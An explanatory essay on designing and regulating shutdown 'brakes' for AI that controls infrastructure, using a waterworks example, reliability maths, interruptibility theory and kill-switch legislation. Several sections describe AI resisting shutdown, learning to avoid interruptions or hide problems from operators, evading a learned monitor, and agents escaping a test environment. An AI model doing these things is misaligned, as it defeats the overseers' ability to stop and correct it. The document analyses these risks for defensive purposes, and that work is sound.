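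### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, although both aircraft had switches that could disconnect MCAS, the automation responsible. MCAS adjusted the stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down. If either of two sensors showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the air, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. To prevent this, they could use two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the automation from the stabiliser's motor.

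The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares three flights on which one sensor gave a false reading. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and turned it off again. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely.

A different crew took the same aircraft on its next flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew used the switches on the control wheel to counter each push, but did not fully offset the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

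Besides triggering MCAS, the false reading made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's unwanted movement and respond at once. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without producing the other alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

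US rules already required that alerts help the crew identify a problem and choose an action, and that they remain intelligible when several occur together. The NTSB recommended design standards for systems that show pilots the most urgent action first. Its chairman said the agency's report did not analyse what the pilots did.

The third flight, an Ethiopian Airlines departure in March 2019, raises a separate problem with the switches, which disconnected the pilots' own electric trim as well as the automation. The flight data suggest that the crew used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. About half a minute before the crash, the pilots briefly used electric trim again, which suggests that someone had used the switches to reconnect it. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

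This design would fail the reset requirement in ISO 13850, because reversing the stop gave control straight back to the automation. It also forced the crew to choose between having no electric trim and sharing it with a faulty system. The tank's stop button should disconnect only the AI and leave the operator's manual pump controls working.

Showing the action first could also make takeovers much faster. The float-operated level switch doesn't use the AI's level sensor, so pressing stop is the right response whether the AI or that sensor is at fault, and the operator can act before knowing which. If this cuts the time spent understanding from six minutes to one and the time spent deciding from two minutes to one, the average response falls from 12 minutes to six. With the same spread as before, the share of takeovers that come too late after the level alarm falls from 34% to about 3%.

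### Testing the interface with real operators

That 3% is only a calculation, and Boeing's assumptions about pilots presumably looked reasonable too. The NTSB recommended that the US aviation regulator develop proper methods for checking such assumptions. Poretschkin and colleagues require a real-world test before an AI application goes into use, in which testers deliberately trigger every relevant malfunction to see whether the application detects it and responds. A test of the interface also has to include the people who will use it.

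The unannounced drills used to time takeovers at the waterworks can also test the interface, if operators keep doing their usual other tasks during them. Each simulated fault should set off every alarm that the real fault would. In some drills, the AI should be behaving correctly, as in a sharp refill after a fire. If every drill calls for a stop, operators will learn to press the button whenever anything happens, and the results will look better than they should.

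Besides timing the slowest responses, the company should treat a wrong press as information about the design:

| What the operator does | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Cuts the pumps' power instead of stopping the AI | Whether the two controls look alike or are too close together |
| Stops the AI during a normal refill | Whether an alarm sounded when nothing was wrong |
| Sees the problem but doesn't press | Whether the rule for stopping is clear, and whether the operator feared blame |
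| Restarts the AI while the fault remains | Whether the screen showed why the brake had acted |

A few successful drills are weak evidence that operators will respond correctly and on time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one response in 20 would be late or wrong, the company needs 59 independent drills without a failure. If one drill fails, it needs 93 in total, with no other failures. A waterworks with six operators, each doing one drill a month, would need about ten months to complete 59. Even then, the drills wouldn't be fully independent, because the same people repeat them. The company should report each operator's first attempt at a new fault separately, and restart the count after any substantial change to the screen or controls.

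Drills can cause accidents if test data stays in the live system. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. When the market opened on Monday, one of its trading desks was still using the test data by mistake, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A simulated reading of 600 m³ left in the tank's control system could cause the flood that the drill was meant to prevent. The waterworks should run most drills on a copy of the screen that has no connection to the pumps. After any drill on the live system, a second person should check the displayed level against the tank itself before the AI takes over again.

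## Whether the brake will work when it is needed

The waterworks may go for months without needing its brake. If the float jams during that time, the broken brake looks the same as a working one until the tank is about to overflow. Engineers therefore estimate a protection's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when it is needed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also describe this as the average fraction of the time between tests that the protection is out of order.

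### The chance that one channel fails

Suppose the tank's brake has a single channel, which is one chain of sensor, logic and switch that can trip by itself. About once per million hours, the channel develops a dangerous undetected failure, which stops it from tripping and gives no sign. Staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A failure is equally likely at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half of the interval:

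> probability of failure on demand = λ × T / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.44%

Here λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and T is the number of hours between tests.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for such figures. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the ranges:

| Level | Share of demands on which the protection fails | Risk reduction |
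|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traffic lights could require SIL 1, while an aircraft's electronic flight controls would need SIL 4. The tank's single channel falls in the SIL 2 range. To qualify for that level, it must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and develop the system.

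In the earlier example, the tank's AI fails twice a year. Suppose operators deal with one of these failures and the automatic trip has to deal with the other. One demand a year is the highest rate for which the standard uses this measure. Above that rate, it limits dangerous failures per hour instead. With a single channel, the tank would overflow about once every 230 years. If the company will accept only one overflow every 1,000 years, the brake must fail on less than 0.1% of demands, which means SIL 3.

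### What a second channel adds

The company could add a second channel, so that either one can trip the brake. The benefit depends on how many failures the two have in common:

> probability that both fail ≈ β × λT / 2 + ((1 − β) × λT)² / 3

β is the share of each channel's failures that disable both at once. The part of the formula before the plus sign covers these common-cause failures, and the rest covers separate failures that happen to overlap. This is a simplified version of the formula in the standard, leaving out repair times and failures that the equipment detects itself.

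| Arrangement | Fails on | Range | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.44% of demands | SIL 2 | 230 years |
| Two channels, no shared failures | 0.0026% | SIL 4 | 39,000 years |
| Two channels, 5% shared | 0.024% | SIL 3 | 4,100 years |
| Two channels, half shared | 0.22% | SIL 2 | 460 years |

Two channels that share even 5% of their failures are about nine times less reliable than two independent channels. If they share half their failures, adding the second channel only halves the risk. To meet the company's target, they can share no more than about 22% of their failures.

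Separate equipment reduces the share of failures that affect both channels, but two identical float switches can still freeze on the same night. A float switch and a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank are less likely to fail together. Each channel also needs its own power supply, wired so that losing power disconnects the AI, much as a broken rope released the spring on Otis's hoist. A power failure then causes a false trip instead of disabling the brake.

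The channels also need separate ways to stop the water. In a worked example from The 61508 Association, three pressure transmitters, duplicated logic and two valves protect a process. The valves account for about 80% of the chance of failure and the logic for less than 0.2%. If both of the tank's channels act through the same pump controls, a fault in those controls disables both. One channel could instead close a valve at the tank's inlet, slowly enough to avoid a pressure surge.

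### Testing for hidden failures

A proof test looks for failures that a protection doesn't reveal by itself. Testing more often can help more than buying more equipment. If staff tested the single channel every month, it would fail on about 0.037% of demands, much less often than two channels that share half their failures and are tested yearly.

That figure assumes the test finds every failure. In The 61508 Association's example, the calculated risk reduction factor is 777 with perfect tests. It falls to 717 after a correction for failures shared among the three transmitters, and to 295 if the tests find only 85% of hidden failures in the valves, 90% in the transmitters and 98% in the logic. The valve test doesn't check for internal leaks, so a leaking valve could stay in service until someone overhauls or replaces it.

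Suppose the tank's yearly test finds 90% of failures and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the equipment after ten years. The single channel then fails on 0.83% of demands instead of 0.44%. To test for a jammed float, someone has to lift the float and check that the pumps slow down. Sending the logic a false "tank full" signal would be easier but would miss that fault.

### A monitor that shares the AI's mistakes

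A learned monitor can work as designed and still fail at the same time as the AI. Suppose both learned from the same three years of records, which include no festival. When a festival doubles demand, both treat the falling water level as a sensor error.

The two-channel figures understate this problem, because the town needs the brake only when the AI has already gone wrong. Suppose the monitor's equipment fails on 0.44% of demands, and the monitor also misses one in ten of the AI's failures because it shares the blind spot that caused them. The brake then fails on about 10.4% of demands, which is too often even for SIL 1. Better hardware would barely lower that rate, because the shared blind spot accounts for 10 of the 10.4 percentage points.

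Running the monitor on the AI's servers adds more faults that can affect both at once, such as a bad software update. A complete crash is the mildest case, because the AI's commands stop and the timer at the waterworks hands control of the pumps to the level switch. It is worse if the monitor freezes while the AI keeps sending commands. To guard against this, the monitor can send the timer its own regular signal, and the pump controls can reject the AI's commands if that signal stops.

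Training the monitor separately helps, but it doesn't make the monitor's mistakes independent of those made by the model it watches. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of 27 programs, written separately to the same specification and each run on a million cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some cases were probably just hard, as a festival may be for any model that has never seen one.

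IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* recommends that the data behind a safety system be independent, diverse and as trustworthy as the safety function itself. This is good advice but doesn't give a value for β. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but find it very difficult to establish by how much.

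### Why learned components lack reliable figures

Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails because thousands of similar relays have worn out. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* distinguishes these random hardware failures from systematic failures, which have a definite cause such as a design error. Only a change to the design, manufacture or procedures removes a systematic failure. A learned monitor's mistakes are mostly systematic, since the same network usually gives the same wrong answer to the same input.

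*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system in which a neural network detects signs in camera images. It models each missed image as a random failure with a constant probability, but acknowledges a worst case in which the network is consistently wrong. If the network misses 1% of images at random, the chance that it misses three in a row is one in a million. If it instead cannot recognise one sign in a hundred, the chance is 1%, because it misses all three images of that sign.

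In principle, testing can measure how often a brake fails, whatever the cause. To be 95% confident that a brake fails less than 1% of the times it is needed, the company needs 299 independent tests without a failure. For less than 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If the brake were needed once a year, collecting that many results from real use would take about 3,000 years. Simulations are faster, but engineers have to choose which situations to simulate. Retraining the monitor also restarts the count.

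Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that testing alone cannot justify claims of very low failure rates. Developers of critical software also rely on understanding how it works, but nobody yet understands a large neural network in enough detail to do this.

*CUBICS* (2026) proposes a more modest approach, which is to estimate each learned component's reliability separately for each kind of situation, record how uncertain each estimate is, and update both as evidence arrives. For the tank, a thousand good results on ordinary days would then not hide that the monitor has data from only two festivals. But *CUBICS* argues that even with such estimates, it may be infeasible to get sound statistical evidence for a claim about a whole system, such as a self-driving car.

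A very simple brake can also be judged by the chance that its design contains no errors at all. Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard this simple "possibly perfect". Suppose the AI gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions, and experts put the chance of any error in the guard's design at 1%. Even if a flawed guard failed every time the AI did, the chance of a dangerous command getting through would be at most one in 100,000 per decision.

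This calculation doesn't require the AI and the guard to fail independently. Whether the guard has a design error was settled before the AI made its decision, so the two chances can be multiplied. The chance of hardware failure must be added, and someone has to justify the 1%. Justifying it seems possible for a float switch and a relay, but not for a network with millions of learned parameters.

A guard without errors can still enforce the wrong rule. Bloomfield and Rushby say that failures of modern aircraft have come from mistakes in validating the safety requirements, not from failures to check that the software met them. They cite the 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal properly with a fault in a single sensor. At the waterworks, an error-free guard with its limit set at 1,300 m³ would let a 1,200 m³ tank overflow.

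### Whether an AI could defeat its brake

All these figures treat failures as accidents, so they don't cover the possibility, which Microsoft raised, that an AI might work around its brake, perhaps by predicting how people would respond. Microsoft's 2023 answer relied on tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which concluded that GPT-4 and Claude were not capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. Later evaluations, including *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), have found that some newer models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down.

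Microsoft reasonably described the tests as a snapshot of the models available at the time and supported further testing. Such tests are a poor basis for a brake because each result applies only to the model tested, and a waterworks will probably replace its AI model several times during the life of its pumps.

If an AI can turn off its brake, its misbehaviour and the brake's failure can have a common cause. The float switch may fail on only 0.44% of demands in a yearly calculation, but that figure doesn't apply if the switch is off whenever the AI misbehaves. The AI needs both a reason and a means to defeat the brake deliberately. Two well-known pieces of theory address the reason.

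### Learning from interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied systems that learn from rewards while people occasionally take control. For example, a warehouse robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes inside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. These interruptions reduce the reward it earns outside, so it may learn to stay inside even though its owners want the boxes brought in.

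A system is safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether it does depends on how its learning rule values the next step.

Suppose the tank's AI is choosing between a fast and a slow refill. After a fast refill, its best next command is worth 10 points, but half the time an operator steps in and sets a cautious flow worth 2. After a slow refill, its best next command is worth 8, and no operator steps in.

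| Learning rule | Values the next step by | Fast refill | Slow refill | Learns to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best command available | 10 | 8 | Fast |
| Sarsa | The command that actually followed | (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 | 8 | Slow |

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. The standard form of Sarsa is not, but they found a small change that makes it so. Standard Sarsa's updates favour behaviour that makes interruptions rarer, which could include keeping the operator from noticing a problem.

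The proof has limits that matter for a real brake. It describes only long-run behaviour, and it assumes the system keeps trying every action often enough to learn its value, so people cannot interrupt it every time from the start. The proof also doesn't automatically extend to large neural networks. An AI that plans ahead could work out that a stop button might prevent it from finishing its task, even if nobody had ever pressed the button.

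Recording the wrong command can also undermine the result. Suppose the AI commands 1,100 m³ an hour and the brake reduces this to 500. If the training data records the 1,100, even Q-learning will attribute what happened next to the wrong command, so the log must record the flow that the brake set.

Safe interruptibility also has a drawback. The AI doesn't learn from being interrupted, so it may later repeat an action that the operator had good reason to stop. The developers have to correct its objective separately.

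### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked when an AI would benefit from leaving its off switch enabled. In their model, the AI tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the tank's AI considers running the tank low overnight to save money. It estimates a 60% chance that this would help the town by 10 points and a 40% chance that it would harm the town by 10 points. The person knows whether the plan is harmful and will stop it if it is.

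| Choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Letting the person decide is best because it keeps the benefit and avoids the harm. The advantage comes entirely from the AI's uncertainty. If the AI were certain that the plan was good, acting at once and asking would both be worth 10, so the AI would gain nothing from keeping the switch.

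The result depends on assumptions that often fail. People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that these weaken the AI's incentive to defer. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, asking is better than acting at once only if the person is wrong less often than the AI expects to be. Suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time. If the AI is 60% confident in its plan, asking is worth 5 points and acting at once is worth 2, so it would still ask. If it is 95% confident, asking is worth 8.5 and acting at once is worth 9, so it would bypass the person.

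The AI estimates its own confidence, and the estimate could be badly wrong. An AI may also become more confident as it learns, so its reason to defer could fade just as people come to rely on it. Asking a person takes time, which the model does not account for, and that person may know only what the AI has told them about the plan.

The most serious problem is the assumption that the AI is trying to do what the person wants. If the developers rewarded the AI only for cheap electricity, it learns nothing from the person's objection about how to earn more reward, so it gains nothing by deferring. The argument is therefore weakest when the developers got the objective wrong, which is one of the cases a brake is meant for.

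In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) makes a related criticism, constructing examples in which programming errors remove an AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argues for systems that obey it under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Developers can more realistically check a small module than everything an AI has learned about human preferences.

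### Keeping the brake out of reach

In practice, the brake should be kept outside anything the AI can change or learn from. The AI then lacks the means to defeat the brake, so designers don't need a theory of why it might try. Bloomfield and Rushby use the phrase "the fox guarding the henhouse" for safety measures that consist of adjusting the model itself.

The rule holds even if AI will not soon outsmart people. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call superintelligent AI a remote threat and a distraction from nearer harms. They still want external monitoring, separation between components and fail-safe mechanisms, because ordinary errors in opaque models are enough to justify them.

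At the waterworks, the AI's login should let it send only one number, the inflow, to the pump controls. It should not let the AI change the limits, the timer, the monitor's software or the logs. The float switch needs no network connection. The AI's supplier should not be able to update the brake along with the model. An operator might also weaken the brake by raising the 1,100 m³ limit on the AI's advice, so two engineers should have to approve any such change, using evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

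It is harder to control what an AI learns than what it can access. If developers penalise the AI in training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to behave badly in ways the monitor doesn't detect, since both reduce the number of alarms. Engineers should still investigate why the brake trips and correct the causes. But they should keep at least one monitor out of training and use it to check whether the correction worked, even though this will slow improvement.

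A direct limit on the process carries less of this risk than a learned monitor. If the AI can't influence the reading, letting it know that the brake trips at 1,100 m³ does little harm, because it can avoid the trip only by keeping the water below that level. A learned monitor's score is a stand-in for good behaviour, so an AI could improve the score without behaving better.

Some hazards are too complicated for a simple device like a float switch to detect, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the checker may then have to use AI. They want such a checker to be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. Greater reliability will be very hard to demonstrate for rare failures, for the same reasons that any learned component's failure rate is hard to establish.

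The waterworks can still use a learned monitor to alert operators, but should leave it out of the calculation that justifies the brake. The same goes for Microsoft's licensed data centre unless the company can show that it protects the tank independently. If only a learned monitor can detect a hazard, a simple restriction on the AI may be safer. For example, the tank has no sensor for stale water, but a fixed rule could require the AI to let the volume fall to 500 m³ once a day before refilling.

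## What laws and standards require

Few government rules on AI would require the waterworks to build such a brake. Some apply to organisations that use AI to run infrastructure, such as a water company, and others apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. An infrastructure rule should keep the town supplied with water after the AI stops, while a frontier-model rule ensures that the developer can stop its model everywhere, including at the waterworks. People often confuse the two kinds of rule because both involve shutting an AI down.

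### Rules for AI that controls infrastructure

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to legally requiring a brake. It treats AI as high-risk when the AI serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, guard against automation bias and override the output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Where relevant, oversight includes built-in limits that the AI cannot override. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act still allows fully automated operation.

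Read literally, Article 14 requires the AI system to halt safely, which may not make the process it controls safe. An AI system that shuts itself down but leaves the pumps running at 1,100 m³ an hour arguably complies, even though the tank overflows. Given the Act's purpose, a court would probably take the pumps into account, but engineers shouldn't have to guess how the law will be interpreted.

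It is also unclear whether the tank's AI is a safety component. It fits the Act's definition, which includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. But one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law without adding duties, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not necessary for it to function. The recital's examples include systems for monitoring water pressure. A supplier could therefore argue that the tank's AI, which controls the pump, is ordinary operating equipment. The Act would then, oddly, regulate an AI monitor but not the AI it monitors.

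These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a pump controller bought in 2026 could run for years without meeting Article 14.

Montana came close to a more practical rule. The first draft of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applied to anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, in whole or in part. They would have had to:

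- be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time";
- consider what a full shutdown might disrupt;
- test a plan, and review it every year, for running the facility without the AI, including a fallback.

This is close to what the tank needs. It refers to the AI's control of the infrastructure, so switching off the AI's computers would not be enough. It also requires the facility to keep operating.

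MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. As passed, the act requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The company must develop this policy "after deploying the system", but has no deadline and no duty to test it. The provision applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define. It exempts AI intended for a "narrow procedural task", and a water company might argue that setting a pump's flow is one.

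The rest of the act may make a stronger rule harder to introduce later. The act mainly limits state and local restrictions on computing, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The first draft listed the ability to shut down an AI and return a facility to human control as one such interest. In the final version, that entry covers only the risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, but a Montana city that wanted to require a brake could no longer cite it as support.

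### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes don't match their intended use. Microsoft used very similar wording for its brake four months later. Under Measure 2.6, a system should be able to fail safely, and safety metrics should reflect real-time monitoring and response times. The framework leaves each organisation to set its own response times.

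In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies recommend keeping people involved in decisions, building in failsafes so that an AI can fail without disrupting operations, and not leaving safety decisions to large language models. The principles are guidance, and there are no penalties for ignoring them.

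Three technical documents go into more detail. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers whether people can control an automated AI system. Sharma and Pursiainen summarise its main subjects as observing the system, transferring control, reacting to uncertainty and verifying that control works. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety-related functions, including the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. The tank's float switch provides such a function. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. IEEE 7009 (2024) is a standard for fail-safe design in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, including ways to measure and test how well they fail safely.

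None of the three is binding unless a law, regulator or contract makes it so. A water company could make them binding by writing them into its purchase contract, which is probably the quickest way.

| Rule | Detection | Disengagement | Safe state | Usable human control | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Overseers can notice anomalies | Stop button or similar | The system halts in a safe state | Overseers have training and authority | Before the system goes on the market |
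| Montana, first draft | None | Disable the AI's control | Fallback keeps the facility running | Return to human control in a reasonable time | Test the plan |
| Montana, as enacted | None | None | None | None | None |
| NIST framework, voluntary | Monitor the system in use | Supersede, disengage or deactivate | Able to fail safely | Assign responsibilities | Evaluate safety regularly |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

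The best-known proposal for frontier models is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

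A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident", which means that, outside structured testing, the AI has:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
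- behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

According to Anadolu Agency, the government would order the company to stop the AI system and could not stop it directly. The company would carry out the order "as soon as practicable", save the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check.

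Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the power as applying to AI that "can cause" catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Sabotage and concealment count as covered incidents even if nobody is hurt, so an order could still come before any harm, but only if someone has noticed the sabotage or concealment.

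The tank example shows how uneven these triggers are, assuming its AI is a covered model. If the level sensor sticks and the street floods, the AI was pursuing the intended goal, so the flood counts only if it kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. If the AI instead ignores an operator's instruction to reduce the inflow, this could count as a loss-of-control scenario even if no water spills, because the bill specifically mentions disobedience in critical infrastructure. Both cases depend on what the developer or operator intended, but the bill doesn't require anyone to record that intent beforehand.

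Under the bill, the Secretary would also consider requiring graduated measures that could start when there is credible evidence of a risk. These range from slowing the model or disabling one of its capabilities to suspending the model, shutting it down, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The higher fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earned $50 billion, which might not be enough to make it comply. The Attorney General could also take a company to court.

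Under the bill, a technical defect that results in a violation doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The bill also doesn't require companies to test the kill switch in advance. A company could therefore find out during an emergency that its kill switch was broken, and avoid a penalty by repairing it within 30 days.

The bill might not have covered the incident that helped prompt it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to others. The testing exclusion may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, the kind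 of testing it mentions by name, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The requirement that a company offer the system to others is a stronger reason to think the bill would not have covered the incident.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January. If it did not pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

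### Other proposals for frontier models

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch, but would let them decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for prescription analysis. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

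Paul's objection is weaker against the AI Kill Switch Act because the Act has two financial thresholds. A small company that sells prescription software would not have to build anything, but if the software ran on a covered model, a shutdown order would still stop it.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is mainly about audits. It would also let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could apply before an incident, unlike an order under Lieu's bill.

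In May 2026, the UK MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give a minister emergency powers to turn off AI systems or whole data centres. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data-centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would need to reduce the risk and begin monitoring for incidents before resuming. They could also challenge a decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it. In September, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a version in the House of Lords for use as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

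The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Elle Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), says the clause gives ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. An inspection might reveal that a company can't stop its model, but ordering a stop is a separate power.

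In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". On 18 September 2026 he signed an order for a study of several safeguards, including a kill switch. The order didn't itself require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of the experts on the study's panel, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

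The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to CalMatters, it recommends that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and that state officials be able to order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. For example, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face intrusion. If the reporting period had started then, it would have ended on 22 July instead of 4 August. According to Random Lengths News, the shutdown protocols would also have to be verified.

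California's proposals were still recommendations at the start of December. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress, even though Democrats won both its chambers in November.

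| Proposal | Detection | Disengagement | Safe state | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Report incidents within 15 days | Stop requests, cut off users or shut down | Regulator considers requiring a backup | Officials check after an order |
| UK amendment (Sobel) | Monitoring before a restart | Turn off the AI or the data centre | No provision reported | Regular emergency exercises |
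| California report | Report incidents within 48 hours | Shut down on a state order | No provision reported | Developers demonstrate a shutdown |

The table has no column for usable human control because the AI Kill Switch Act sets no requirements for alarms, displays or the stop control, and reports on the other two proposals mention no such requirements.

### Arguments over a mandatory kill switch

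Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a mandate could make AI less safe. He expects companies to meet only the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety", when they would otherwise have competed to be safer. Customers might also take compliance as evidence that a product is safe.

This argument assumes that companies compete on safety without a rule. The Kiteworks survey suggests that many don't, at least among those using AI agents, since 79% had no tested way to shut one down quickly. A minimum standard would be an improvement for them. But Thierer's criticism does apply to a standard that companies can meet with an untested switch, and the AI Kill Switch Act comes close to being one. California's proposal is better in this respect because companies would have to demonstrate a shutdown,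 which would show them whether it works.

Thierer also worries about competition, because US law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and about abuse, because a government that can switch off a communications technology could use that power against speech. A 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because of concerns about speech, according to Reason. Lieu's bill would give companies some protection by letting them petition a federal appeals court or ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order.

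The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary has five days to decide, so a mistaken shutdown order could last a week before anyone has to review it. It could do serious harm in that time. The tank, for example, lasts 72 minutes with its pumps off. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies business continuity as a concern for companies that rely on these models.

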